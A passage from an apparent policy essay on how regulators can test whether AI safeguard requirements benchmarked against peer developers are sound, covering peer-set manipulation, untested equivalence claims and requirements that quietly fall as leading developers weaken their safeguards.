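If the regulator chose the peer set to move the median, the list of peers will often have appeared after the scores. An outsider can test the choice of peers by removing each developer in turn and recalculating the median. If the requirement jumps from $307 to above $14,200, as it can here, it depends mostly on which peers were chosen, and the regulator should have a better reason for that choice than convenience.

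Safeguards that exist in name only tend to have vague descriptions. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* cites a Google DeepMind report that didn't specify whether the company used classifiers to block bad outputs. Testing gives clearer evidence. If switching a safeguard off doesn't change how many attacks succeed, the developer shouldn't get credit for it, and the regulator shouldn't require it of other developers.

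A requirement copied from an untested claim, such as a company's announcement that it has reached SL4, usually has no model version, test date or outside tester behind it.

A developer that claims equivalence without testing it will give the regulator design documents, an average score across unrelated risks, or results from a few dozen attacks that it chose itself. Leaving out figures for harmless questions is also suspicious.

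The hardest failure to notice is a requirement that falls as the leading developers weaken their safeguards, because each reduction can look like an ordinary update. Stelling and colleagues warn that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise unless companies publish what changed and why. The regulator should keep a similar public log of its own requirements. If the required protection drops while models grow more capable, and the log has no test result that explains the drop, the regulator is probably lowering its requirement because the leaders lowered their safeguards.
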